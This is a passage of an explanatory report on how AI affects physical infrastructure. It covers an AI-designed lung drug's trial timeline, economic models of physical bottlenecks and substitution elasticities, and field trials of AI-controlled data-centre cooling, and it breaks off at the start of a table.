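# How far AI changes physical and material infrastructure

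## The question and the four ways AI can affect physical things

Physical infrastructure means the long-lived buildings, roads, pipes, power lines and factories an economy runs on, and the materials in them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that takes in and produces information, so it can alter a bridge or a power line only through something else, such as a motor, a builder who follows a drawing, or a purchase order. In 2026 AI systems settled mathematical problems that had been open for decades. People who follow the field closely disagree about whether AI can change physical things that quickly.

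### A proof and a drug

Two results from the autumn of 2026 show the gap. The first is a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, which the mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. According to the conjecture, a wave may concentrate very sharply, but only briefly, so at a typical moment it is far less concentrated than in the worst case. Larry Guth, Hong Wang and Ruixiang Zhang proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. On October 18, 2026, a model at OpenAI produced a proof for every dimension. One day later OpenAI had a version in Lean, a program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from stated definitions and rules of logic. The dates come from *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026), a report on the Chinese technology site DoNews.

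Nobody had to build or measure anything to prove the theorem, but some slow work remained after the proof. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, published on October 26, described the company's manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups to make sense of them.

The second result is rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs and commonly kills within a few years of diagnosis. The drug blocks a protein called TNIK. AI drove both the choice of TNIK as a target and the design of the molecule, according to PUMCH's *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis*, an account from the Beijing hospital whose doctors ran the earlier trial. In September, the drug's developer, Insilico Medicine (2026), announced that it had dosed the first patient in Phase 3, the large randomised trial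 that normally comes before approval. *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug* (Proffitt, 2026) reports that the company hopes for approval in September 2030, four years after the first dose.

AI did save time on this kind of work. *AI Meets IPF*, by Insilico's researchers, reports that the company takes 13 months on average from starting a project to naming a molecule fit for human trials, against an industry average of two and a half to four years. By the company's own figures, it saves 17 to 35 months per drug. After that, the advantage mostly ends. "You're moving with the speed of traffic," Insilico's chief executive, Alex Zhavoronkov, told reporters, as quoted by Proffitt. The company identified TNIK as a target at the end of 2019, nearly eleven years before the approval it hopes for.

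According to Proffitt, Insilico plans to give the first dose in September 2026 and allows about 26 months, until November 2028, to enrol all the patients. The last patient then takes the drug or a placebo for 52 weeks, and first results should follow about a month later, in December 2029. The company would need three more months to file its application, and it expects regulators to take about six months to decide, which brings the total to 48 months. If AI reduced the analysis, the application and the regulators' review to nothing, it would save ten months and leave 38. AI might also shorten enrolment by helping to find eligible patients faster, but it cannot shorten the 52-week course of treatment. That would require a different trial design, with an early measurement that regulators trusted as a substitute for a year of lung-function data.

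Most physical infrastructure lies somewhere between these two cases. Proving theorems suits AI unusually well because a computer can check the answer. Drug trials are unusually slow because the product can harm people and the disease progresses at its own pace. By contrast, an operator can try a new setting for a building's cooling system in an afternoon, without a placebo group.

### Why people disagree

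In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for the 372 papers OpenAI had released on October 6, before the local smoothing proof. He also thought that people who dwell on this misunderstand mathematical progress, which he believed eventually leads to progress in science and technology. He had no doubt that mathematicians who understood the new ideas could do new things with them, some of practical value. On this view, the physical effects are only delayed, and AI's short record in the physical world is weak evidence of how much it will eventually change.

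Zhavoronkov's remark about traffic suggests instead that if the slow steps are physical, many more good ideas may only lengthen the queue for those steps. In economists' models of such bottlenecks, the slowest input limits the whole process.

People on both sides can accept the rentosertib timetable, but they disagree about how much the slow steps will speed up. Some expect the delays to shrink as robots take over building, testing and repair, and some go further and argue that automated factories could build more automated factories. Others expect much less improvement because concrete must cure, officials must grant permits, and owners will not replace some equipment for thirty years. Evidence can help settle these claims, but it has to be about the particular steps and industries involved.

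### Cognitive tasks, physical tasks and the loop between them

A cognitive task is work whose inputs and outputs are information, such as design, planning or coding. A physical task requires someone or something to move, shape, join or measure matter. OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026) lists the parts of research that the company thinks AI can speed up: digesting the literature, turning ideas into mathematics and code, setting up simulations, checking calculations, searching large design spaces and deciding which experiments look most promising. These are all cognitive tasks, and the list does not include carrying out the experiments.

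The distinction applies to tasks, and most jobs include both cognitive and physical ones. An electrician reads a wiring diagram and works out where a fault must be, which is cognitive, then opens the wall and replaces the cable, which is physical. Measurement is physical work because an instrument has to be in contact with the thing it measures. In the rentosertib trial, the main measurement is the yearly decline in forced vital capacity, the volume of air a person can blow out after a full breath. Insilico Medicine plans to collect it from 320 people at 47 centres in China, according to its stock exchange notice *英矽智能Rentosertib启动III期临床试验* (2026). A language model can write the protocol and analyse the readings, but the patients still have to come in and breathe into a machine.

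Physical projects also include time spent on neither kind of task. For most of those 52 weeks, nobody is working on a given patient, and the researchers are waiting for a difference in lung function to become large enough to detect.

Where AI acts on equipment directly, it does so through a loop with three parts. A sensor turns some physical quantity, such as temperature, into data. A model takes the data and computes what to do. An actuator, meaning a device such as a motor or valve that turns a control signal into motion or force, carries it out. The equipment responds, the sensor takes a new reading, and the cycle starts again. The time for one cycle is the sum of four parts:

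cycle time = sensing + computing + actuating + physical response

In an office cooling system, the thermometer reading might take 1 second, the computation 10 seconds, the valve 30 seconds, and the water in the pipes 15 minutes to settle at its new temperature. One cycle would then last 941 seconds, and a model that computes a hundred times faster would shorten it by about 1%. These numbers are invented but plausible.

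A *better* model can save time even if no part of the loop gets faster. If it picks the right valve setting on the first try where the old one needed five, the building reaches a good state in a fifth of the time. Similarly, AI may help drug development more by sending fewer bad molecules into trials than by shortening any single trial, but only finished trials can show whether it does.

The loop also explains why the proof could come so quickly. When a model writes a proof in Lean, the checker acts as the sensor and editing the text acts as the actuator. The whole loop runs inside a computer, so the model can repeat it thousands of times without waiting for anything outside.

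### Four routes from AI to matter

AI can reach the physical world by four routes, and a finding about one of them is weak evidence about the others.

**Operating existing equipment.** Software adjusts machines that are already installed. In the cooling system above, for example, it changes the settings but leaves the pipes, pumps and valves the same. This approach can be quick because it requires little construction beyond adding some sensors and a connection to the controls. Better settings can bring a plant closer to its best possible performance, but they cannot make a pump move more water than its motor allows.

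**Designing things that people then make.** AI proposes a molecule, an alloy or a machine part, and people make and test it. The drug rentosertib was developed this way. The possible gain is larger than with new settings, because the product itself can be new. But each round of design and testing involves laboratories, factories and regulators, and can take years.

**Acting through robots and vehicles.** A model controls its own actuators to do physical tasks. In a driverless taxi, a model uses data from cameras and other sensors to adjust the steering and brakes many times a second. This is the only one of the four routes in which AI takes over physical work from people, so most hope of speeding up the slow steps depends on it. Its reach depends on how reliable the machines are and how many exist.

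**Causing construction through demand.** AI companies need chips and electricity, so they pay for buildings, cables and power plants. When a company orders a data centre, the local utility may have to install a new transformer. No AI system designs or controls anything here. The effect comes from spending, so it would occur even if the models were useless, as long as investors believed in them.

The routes can combine. A robot may assemble a part that another AI system designed, in a factory built to supply data centres. It still helps to ask which route led to any reported effect. A new power line for a data centre shows that AI has changed the physical world, but it isn't evidence that AI can build power lines more cheaply.

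### Grades of evidence

Much of the disagreement also comes from people citing different kinds of results as equivalent. Most results that companies and researchers report fall into five grades.

| Grade | What someone has shown | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Computed prediction | A model or simulation gives a promising answer | Whether real matter behaves that way |
| Laboratory result | The thing works under controlled conditions, usually in small amounts | Whether it works in its intended setting |
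| Pilot | It works there for a limited time or number of users | Whether anyone would pay the full cost |
| Paid use | Customers buy it and keep using it | Whether it is common enough, and good enough, to matter to an industry |
| Change in output or cost statistics | An industry produces more, or at lower cost | How much of the change AI caused |

Rentosertib has passed through the first two grades and is in the third. The ranking of TNIK as a drug target was a computed prediction. Laboratory work then produced a molecule, and a Phase 2a trial tested it in a small number of patients. AJMC's *AI Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* reports that patients on the placebo lost 20.3 millilitres of lung capacity on average, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 116.1 to a gain of 75.6. That range is too wide to establish even that these patients got worse during the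 trial, and it makes any comparison with the treated groups imprecise. The quality-of-life data were largely inconclusive. The investigators found the results encouraging and asked for longer trials in larger and more varied groups. In *AI Meets IPF*, which accompanied the Phase 2a results, Insilico's researchers wrote that the speed of AI-powered discovery doesn't matter unless the drugs prove safe and effective in trials, and that at that time no drug discovered this way had made it through clinical testing.

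Each step up can fail for a different reason. A prediction can fail in the laboratory because the model left something out, or because nobody knows how to make what was predicted. Laboratory results come from clean samples and skilled staff, but the intended setting may have dirt, vibration and tired workers. A pilot often has the developer's own engineers on site and a price that does not cover their time. People also tend to publish the attempts that worked, which creates a selection effect at every grade.

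The last step, from paid use to a change in statistics, depends largely on the size of the total effect. If control software cut a building's energy use by 10%, and 2% of a country's buildings installed it, the total energy use of the country's buildings would fall by 0.2%, assuming those buildings were of average size. One mild winter would hide a change that small. Flat statistics therefore do not show that a technology has failed, because it can succeed in a pilot without noticeably changing them.

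Similar gaps exist inside software. Alongside the local smoothing proof, OpenAI released a disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Roughly, the hypothesis was that the worst-case time needed to solve a certain kind of logical puzzle must grow exponentially with the number of yes-or-no variables, *n*. The disproof is an algorithm that does better. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* that OpenAI has not demonstrated a practical replacement for the puzzle-solving programs that industry uses. Apart from a smaller factor, the bound that Lean checked puts the running time at 2 to the power of a constant times *n*(log log *n*)²/√(log *n*). If the constant is 1 and the logarithms are natural, the exponent for 100 variables is about 109, while trying every combination needs an exponent of only 100. The theorem is about what happens as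 *n* grows without limit, so it doesn't guarantee a faster solution to a factory's scheduling problem, which has a fixed size.

Technologies move through the grades at different speeds and can skip some of them. New control software may go from a simulation to a paying customer within months if the customer can switch back to the old settings whenever something looks wrong. The demand route mostly skips the lower grades, because an order for chips or transformers is a purchase from the start. Enough such orders will show up in statistics on construction and electricity use. Those statistics measure how much infrastructure AI consumes. Finding out whether AI makes infrastructure cheaper or faster to build would require data on costs and completion times.

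## How physical bottlenecks limit the gain from cheap cognitive work

Economists study bottlenecks with a production function, a formula that turns amounts of inputs into an amount of output. A simple version has two inputs, cognitive work (C) and physical work (P). AI makes C cheap and plentiful. How much this raises output depends largely on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other.

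### An example with two inputs

The usual formula keeps this elasticity the same however much of each input people use, so economists call it the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function. With output Y, elasticity σ and equal weights on the two inputs, it is

Y = [½ C^((σ−1)/σ) + ½ P^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

An elasticity of 0.5 means that when cognitive work becomes 1% cheaper relative to physical work, firms raise the ratio of cognitive to physical work by only about 0.5%. The exponent (σ−1)/σ is then −1, and the formula reduces to the harmonic mean:

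Y = 2CP / (C + P)

If C and P both start at 1, output is 1. Raising C to 10 while P stays at 1 lifts output to 20/11, or about 1.82. Raising C to a million brings output very close to 2, and more cognitive work cannot raise it past 2.

The same arithmetic applies to a project with two consecutive stages of equal length. Suppose a firm spends six months designing a building and six months constructing it. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, the project takes 6.6 months instead of twelve, so a firm that handles one project at a time finishes 1.82 times as many projects in the same period. If design took no time at all, the firm would finish twice as many.

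With an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes the square root of C times P. The tenfold rise in C now gives 3.16, and a millionfold rise gives 1,000.

| Elasticity | Output when C = 10 | Output when C is unlimited |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
| 0.5 | 1.82 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.16 | No ceiling |
| 2 | 4.33 | No ceiling |

The elasticity of substitution between cognitive work and physical inputs depends on whether people can keep using thought in place of materials and manual effort. A structural engineer does this when a more careful calculation saves steel. But no calculation will eliminate the steel in a bridge, so an elasticity below 1 seems right for a single bridge. It is less obviously right for a whole economy, where people can also travel less and spend the money on something else.

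When the elasticity is below 1, improving the scarce input also raises output more than improving the abundant one. At an elasticity of 0.5, with C at 10 and P at 1, doubling C would raise output from 1.82 to 1.90, while doubling P would raise it to 3.33.

The argument so far holds P fixed, but people who lose cognitive work to AI can take up physical work, which would raise P. At an elasticity of 0.5, the ceiling is twice P. If the two kinds of work started with equal numbers of workers and half the cognitive workers moved, the ceiling would rise from 2 to 3 times the original P. If they all moved, it would rise to 4 times. This assumes that a former accountant lays cable as well as an electrician does, which would take years of training at best. Something similar can happen within a single job. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, models a worker who divides a fixed amount of time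 among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker spends the freed time doing the others better. For example, a site manager who no longer writes schedules can walk the site more often. There is still a ceiling in both cases, but it is higher.

### Baumol's cost disease

In 1967 the economist William Baumol described an economy in which productivity grows quickly in some activities and hardly at all in others. Employers in the slow activities have to raise wages to keep workers from leaving for the fast ones, so the slow activities become relatively more expensive. If customers cannot easily do without the slow activities, those activities take up a growing share of spending. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

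In the two-input example with an elasticity of 0.5, cognitive work earns half of all income at the start. After the amount of cognitive work (C) rises tenfold, it earns only one eleventh. Economic growth then depends mostly on the other input, which earns the remaining ten elevenths.

Automation can shrink or increase an industry's share of the economy. In Epoch AI's *Consequences of Automating Remote Work*, Matthew Barnett points out that farming once made up most of many countries' output and, after a long period of automation, is now 1–2% of the American economy. The British textile industry's share grew because powered looms and spinning machines made cloth cheap and people bought far more of it.

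Computers may be the closest precedent for AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, report that computers' share of income in American private business rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the boom of the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, while computing power grew enormously. They interpret the fall as a sign of an elasticity below 1. The earlier rise is harder to explain this way. Firms may have put computers to new uses faster than the price fell, and AI could go through a similar phase.

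### Weak links

Real production involves thousands of tasks. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones modeled AI as automating a growing share of them. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), a review of this literature, reports that they found AI could in principle produce runaway growth, but that the sectors hardest to improve would hold growth back. Economists call tasks that hold back growth in this way weak links. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) gives Charles Jones's best-known illustration, the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost in 1986 after a rubber seal failed.

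In Jones and Tonetti's model, people or machines can do any given task, and firms use whichever is cheaper. Across tasks, however, the elasticity is only 0.3, a value that the two economists assume. Their formula for the gain from making some tasks unlimited and free is

gain = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

where s is the share of income that those tasks earn today. Setting s to ½ and σ to 0.5 gives the ceiling of 2 from the earlier example. Software earns about 2% of American GDP, so unlimited software would raise GDP by about 2% at an elasticity of 0.5, and by less at 0.3.

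For cognitive work as a whole, they assume AI takes over tasks worth a third of GDP. At an elasticity of 0.3, performing these tasks in unlimited quantity would raise GDP by about 19% (their preliminary draft gives 18%). At 0.5 the gain would be 50%, and at 0.75 GDP would be 3.4 times as high. At an elasticity of 0.3, even unlimited automation of 95% of the economy would multiply GDP by only about 3.6.

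These are one-off gains. To study growth over time, Jones and Tonetti first estimate that 87% of the growth in American business productivity up to 2023 would not have happened if the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950. On this account, most of the benefit came from automating more tasks, since machines improve faster than people do, and much less came from improving the machines on tasks already automated. The estimate requires a year-by-year history of which tasks were automated. Nobody had compiled one, so the two economists asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool for it, and they call the resulting measurement "heroic".

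Their projections vary widely. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, incomes in 2060 are 13% higher than they would be with constant growth. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% a year by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) gives annual growth in this fast case as 13%, apparently from a different draft, and considers even that too slow. It predicts at least 30%, mainly because it expects automation to happen earlier.

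The weak links in the model can include non-physical work. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that people may keep doing for decades include rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class and negotiating a delicate deal. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) adds that computers invert matrices quickly, but people still decide which matrix to invert. If AI learns to make that kind of decision, the remaining weak links will be more physical than the historical average, so past data will be a poor guide to how fast they stop limiting output.

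Critics also object that the model treats the list of tasks as fixed. Jones and Tonetti do allow new methods for an old task, such as tilling soil with a satellite-guided tractor instead of an ox. But firms can also rearrange tasks. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) models firms that group neighbouring steps into chains for AI to carry out, with a person managing each chain. Improvements in AI can then have little effect until they make a longer chain worthwhile, at which point the gain comes all at once. A comparable change in construction would be to build bathrooms in a factory and lift them into place. The plumbing remains physical work, but each hour of it may produce more.

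In Jones and Tonetti's model, new ideas improve all tasks through a single stock of knowledge. Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that, in practice, inventors have reason to work on the tasks that hold output back, because the more a bottleneck costs, the more people can earn by removing it. Coey concedes that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model with them. The argument is still a good one, and it applies to AI researchers as much as to human ones. Even if it is right, the extra effort on bottlenecks may fail.

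### Can computers do the physical tasks?

The answer to this question determines the results of another pair of models. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to turn computing power into every kind of useful work. Each task requires some number of calculations to replace one unit of human work. Restrepo assumes that this number eventually becomes finite for all tasks, including physical ones, because computers can control machines.

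He then separates bottleneck work, which growth cannot continue without, from supplementary work, which can stay constant without limiting growth. He gives producing energy and maintaining infrastructure as possible examples of bottleneck work, and hospitality as an example of supplementary work. As computing power grows without limit, computers end up doing at least part of every kind of bottleneck work. Output then grows at the same rate as computing power, and workers' share of income falls towards zero.

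*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (Bara, 2025) splits tasks into cognitive and physical ones. It assumes that physical tasks take much more computing power to automate, since movements that are easy for people are often hard for machines. It also assumes that some essential physical tasks can't be automated with any amount of computing power, and as a result workers in the model keep a constant share of income forever.

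That result follows mostly from the assumption that no amount of computing can do certain essential tasks. People must then go on doing them, and their employers must go on paying them. Bara suggests energy use and the need to react in real time as possible reasons why a task might require infinite computing, but he does not derive that requirement from either. People do these tasks with bodies that run on food, so physics does not forbid them. He also gives a version that assumes a limit on computing instead of a limit on robots. In that version the tasks require a finite amount of computing, and people keep the work if the world's computing power stops growing before it reaches that amount.

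His own numerical example has neither limit, and machines eventually replace all workers. Computing power starts at 10^22 operations a year and grows by about 22% annually. It reaches the 10^23 needed to replace all cognitive workers after 11.5 years, and the 10^30 needed to replace physical workers after about 92 years. Workers' share of income falls from 100% to 50% at the first date and to zero at the second.

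The 92 years depend heavily on the growth rate. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, cite a figure from the research group Epoch AI that the cumulative computing power devoted to frontier models doubles every six months. At that pace, the same hundred-millionfold increase would take about 13 years. But the figure covers only frontier models, not all the world's computers, and nobody knows whether chip factories and power plants could sustain that pace for 13 years. The example also has the equivalent of only half a million full-time workers. Reaching a thousand times as many would take about 35 more years at Bara's rate, or five more at the faster one. These inputs are too uncertain for the example to date the automation of physical work even to the right decade.

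Bara's model allows rapid growth, though it is also easy to misread as a model of slow growth. He sets the elasticity of substitution between cognitive and physical work at 1, so physical work puts no ceiling on output. With equal weights on the two kinds of work and his rate of growth in computing, output would grow by about 10% a year even if people did all the physical work forever and their number never rose. The permanent human tasks protect wages in this model, but they would cause stagnation only if the elasticity were below 1.

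Neither model contains a stock of robots. Restrepo's definition of computing power also covers energy, but a computer still needs a robot arm to lay bricks. Growiec and colleagues include robots by treating machines of every kind, including computer hardware, as one input and the instructions for them as another. The two inputs complement each other, so once AI supplies the instructions cheaply, growth depends on how fast people and machines can produce more hardware. The supply of hardware can grow, unlike a fixed supply of human manual labor.

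### Automation where the data are

The scarce input may be data rather than computing power. AI systems learn from examples, and for many jobs those examples come from people doing the work. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) builds on this fact with a model in which every unit of a task that anyone completes adds to the data on that task. More data make machines better at the task, with diminishing returns, and firms switch from people to machines once machines are cheaper.

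Bottlenecks can lead to full automation because they keep people producing data about the tasks that machines do badly. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1 or less, the economy cannot do without these tasks, so people keep doing them in large quantities until machines eventually take over every task. When tasks can replace each other very easily, the economy may instead concentrate capital in the tasks that already have plenty of data and leave the others to people permanently.

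The approach to full automation is slow, though. In the basic version, which holds the amounts of capital and labour fixed, the share of tasks left to people shrinks as a power of time. For example, a share that fell in proportion to 1/t and reached 10% after ten years would not reach 1% until year 100. Machines could do the remaining tasks, but people keep them because they do them more cheaply. When Farboodi and colleagues also let the economy build up capital, output grows to infinity in a finite time.

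Data on one task can also help machines learn another. If data help a lot within a group of well-recorded tasks but only a little outside it, machines quickly take over that group while people still do most of the work elsewhere. Software fits this description because programming leaves a complete record of the work. Bricklaying produces data that a model can learn from only after someone attaches cameras or sensors. Farboodi and colleagues allow for such a "cold start", in which machines are useless at a task until there are enough data, but they think that hired experts and video can get most tasks past that threshold.

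Their conclusion assumes that, given enough data, machines become productive without limit at *any* task. This assumption is as strong as Bara's, but in the opposite direction. They base it on the fall in language models' errors as training data grow, and acknowledge that getting from there to economic productivity is a substantial step. Even perfect judgement would not let a robot avoid physical delays, such as the time concrete takes to cure.

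Lashkari, Li and colleagues (2026) add in *AI and Scale* that training a model for a particular task has a fixed cost, so AI competes best on tasks that are repeated many times. This favours a factory that inspects a million identical parts over a contractor who repairs old bridges, each with different faults.

### How well anyone knows the elasticity

Much depends on this number, but the available estimates are for pairs of inputs other than cognitive and physical tasks.

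Most studies of the elasticity of substitution look at capital and labour. Jones and Tonetti cite a meta-analysis that estimates an average of 0.3, and newer papers with values between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these as upper bounds on the elasticity between tasks, because firms can also respond to prices by changing which tasks they automate. But capital includes both laptops and excavators, so these estimates do not measure how well one can replace the other.

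Barnett divided work into remote work, which a person can do entirely from home with a computer, and everything else. He had the language model GPT-4o sort the tasks in a US government database of occupations, and it labelled 34% of them remote. To estimate how easily remote work can replace other work, he looked at the COVID-19 pandemic. About a third of American workers moved online, and GDP fell by 9.2% between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, less than many economists had expected. Fitting a CES function to data since 2008 gave him an elasticity of substitution of 12.9, which he advises readers to take "with a huge grain of salt". He used 10 for his optimistic case and 0.5 for his pessimistic one, assuming in both that half the displaced remote workers would find other work. GDP about doubles in the pessimistic case and grows more than tenfold in the optimistic one.

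*Comment on Barnett (2025)*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes the pandemic estimate on two grounds. The tasks that moved online were the ones best suited to it, so they reveal little about the tasks that did not move, and government stimulus supported output at the same time. A more basic problem is that the pandemic mostly tested whether cognitive work needs an office, and hardly tested whether it can replace physical work. An engineer who moves from an office to a kitchen table is still doing the same cognitive task. The same objection applies to Eberly, Haskel and Mizen's estimate of an elasticity above 1 between work at home and work at the workplace.

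| Pair of inputs | Estimated elasticity | Source | Main weakness for this question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital and labour | 0.3 to 0.7 | Studies cited by Jones and Tonetti | Capital does both cognitive and physical tasks |
| Remote and other work | 12.9 | Barnett | Mostly reflects the pandemic, when the easiest tasks moved |
| Home and workplace work | Above 1 | Eberly and colleagues | Measures where people work |
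| Skilled and unskilled labour | Mostly 1 to 3, perhaps 4 after correcting for publication bias | Meta-analysis cited by Barnett | Surgeons are skilled and do physical work |
| Goods that industries buy from each other | Close to 0 | Study cited in *Comment on Barnett (2025)* | Compares products, not kinds of work |

Estimates of the elasticity of substitution range from almost zero to almost 13, partly because they differ in scope. A builder who runs out of cement cannot use more glass instead, but an economy short of cement can put up more timber buildings over several years. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* models this formally. Within each firm, the work of managing AI and manual work combine in fixed proportions, so the elasticity is zero. Yet across many firms that use AI with differing success, the economy as a whole behaves as if the elasticity were positive. This supports the reply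 that elasticities rise over time, as customers switch to firms and products that need less of the scarce input.

A very large increase in one input can instead lower the elasticity of substitution. *Comment on Barnett (2025)* models an economy with an accounting firm and a bricklaying firm, both of which use some remote and some non-remote work. In one version, the overall elasticity starts slightly above 10 because customers readily switch between the two firms' products, but within each firm the two kinds of work can hardly replace each other. As remote work becomes abundant, this limit within firms becomes the dominant factor, the overall elasticity falls below 1, and output levels off at about 2.3 times its starting level. Data from before the increase would not have shown that this would happen, so even a good estimate from today's economy would be an unreliable basis for predicting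 the effects of a thousandfold rise in cognitive work.

### Three views of the coming years

Physical bottlenecks explain little of why the lowest of the well-known forecasts is so low. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the economist Daron Acemoglu multiplied the share of tasks that AI would affect by the average cost saving on them. This is a version of Hulten's theorem, which holds for small changes. In Fortune (2024), he said he expected AI to meaningfully affect about 4.6% of American tasks within ten years, with an average gain of about 14%. Multiplying these figures gives a rise of roughly 0.66% over the whole decade in total factor productivity, the output from a given amount of labour and capital.

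Both inputs to Acemoglu's figure describe the AI of 2023. *AI Economics* (2026), a comparison on a personal website, traces the first to a list of tasks that GPT-4 could in principle do, about a quarter of which he judged worth automating. It traces the second to experiments from 2022 and 2023 in which people worked 1.2 to 1.6 times as fast. It also cites Anthropic's figures for late 2025, which put the speedup at 9 to 12 times on tasks people brought to its model Claude. The two sets of speedups are not comparable, because people bring Claude the tasks it is good at. Still, systems that prove decades-old conjectures can clearly do more than GPT-4 could, and Acemoglu wrote in 2024 that great progress in the models might overturn his figure. In June 2026 he told Fortune (2026) that really large gains would need something close to AGI, and that he doubted it was near.

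Jones and Tonetti calculate that unlimited cognitive work would raise output by about 19%, even with an elasticity of 0.3. That is nearly thirty times Acemoglu's figure, which shows how much the result depends on the assumption about AI's capability. Acemoglu's estimate is therefore weak evidence that physical bottlenecks will keep the gains small.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue that slow adoption delays AI's effects. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides based on their joint work, Narayanan distinguishes four stages: the invention of a method, the products people build on it, the adoption of those products, and the slow changes users then make to their work. He sees a big gap between models and useful products. Electric motors are a good precedent. Factories took decades to get much out of them because owners first had to rearrange their buildings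 and routines. In a later guide on their site AI as Normal Technology, the two write that their view does not depend on any one model being disappointing. By the same reasoning, an impressive model does not refute it, and only evidence about adoption could. They admit that opposing worldviews can each seem self-evident to the people who hold them. Their argument looks strongest for infrastructure, where owners replace equipment rarely and a failed experiment can kill someone.

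Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, accepts many of the same obstacles but expects much faster change. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* lists five limits on the returns to abundant intelligence: the speed of the outside world, the need for data, the complexity of some systems, human constraints such as laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He thought these would hold AI back heavily at first, but that it would later find ways around most of them, for instance by designing experiments that need less time. In terms of the production function, he expects both P and the elasticity to rise. His boldest forecast was for biology, where he thought AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress into five to ten. Rentosertib's timetable has no such shortcut so far, since every patient receives 52 weeks of treatment.

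## AI in plants, grids and factories that already exist

AI can often improve existing equipment without new construction, because most large equipment already has automatic controls. An engineer chooses a target, or set-point, such as 7°C for the water leaving a chiller, and a simple controller adjusts a valve or motor to hold it. AI usually leaves these controllers in place and picks better set-points. A model uses sensor data to predict what each combination of set-points would do. A program called an optimiser then discards the combinations that look unsafe and picks the cheapest of the rest. The local controls or a human operator apply the chosen set-points.

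### Cooling at Google's data centres

The servers in a data centre turn almost all their electricity into heat. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings. Operators learned from it, for example, that spreading the cooling work over more machines saved energy, but they found that applying the recommendations by hand took too much effort. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which applied the settings itself.

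Every five minutes, this version took readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predicted how different settings would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the settings predicted to use the least energy while meeting a list of safety limits. It sent these settings to the data centre, where the local control system checked them against its own limits before applying them. Operators could take over at any time. Google also confined the AI to a narrow range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

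The saving in energy per unit of cooling grew from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later, compared with performance before the AI took control. Google averaged over twelve months, which evens out the seasons, but the 30% also includes the effect of anything else that changed in the meantime, such as new equipment. According to the Uptime Institute's *AI cooling optimization* (2026), people in the industry still cite Google's better-known 2016 report of up to 40% less cooling energy, though such figures may be a poor guide to what another operator could save.

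### A controlled comparison

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) reports a fairer test of a similar system at two chiller plants, which make cold water for air conditioning. One plant served a university campus, and the other a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. For three months at each site, the AI and a conventional controller ran the plant on alternate days. The researchers excluded the first two hours after each handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the campus and 13% less at the other site. Engineers had retuned the conventional controller beforehand, so the saving at an average plant might be larger.

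At each step the program considered about 100,000 combinations of 12 settings. Several neural networks predicted the results, and the spread among their answers served as a measure of uncertainty. Let μ_E be the average prediction of energy use and σ_E its spread, and let μ_c and σ_c be the same for a quantity with a safety limit *u*. The program discarded every combination for which

μ_c + ασ_c > u

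and from the rest it usually took the one with the lowest μ_E + ασ_E. The number α sets how heavily uncertainty counts. Suppose α is 1, and the networks predict 500 kilowatts for one combination, give or take 10, and 490 for another, give or take 30. The two score 510 and 520, so the program picks the first. Now and then it favoured uncertain combinations instead, because it could get data about them only by trying them.

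The AI learned to run the cooling towers harder in some conditions. The towers used more power but produced colder water, which cut the chillers' power use by a larger amount.

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats this as the main case for controlling commercial cooling with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own actions. But it cautions that the evidence is "two live field experiments rather than a broad durable rollout".

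### What operators have deployed since

Since 2021, Meta has used AI to control how much air the fans supply at one group of its data centres. The company trained the model in a physical simulation of the building so that errors during training would not affect the real one. *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) reports 20% less fan energy and 4% less water, and says Meta was extending the method to its other existing data centres.

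*Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial in which AI controlled the fans and cold-water valves in two server rooms of a commercial data centre in China. It reports energy savings of 14% to 21% with no breach of the temperature limits. The 21% comes from comparing a single day in November with parts of two days in May, although a longer trial with two weeks under each controller also found savings. The percentages cover only the cooling units inside the rooms. They exclude the chillers, which probably had to work a little harder because the AI slowed the fans and opened the water valves slightly wider.

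| Source | Equipment | Baseline | Length | Reported saving |
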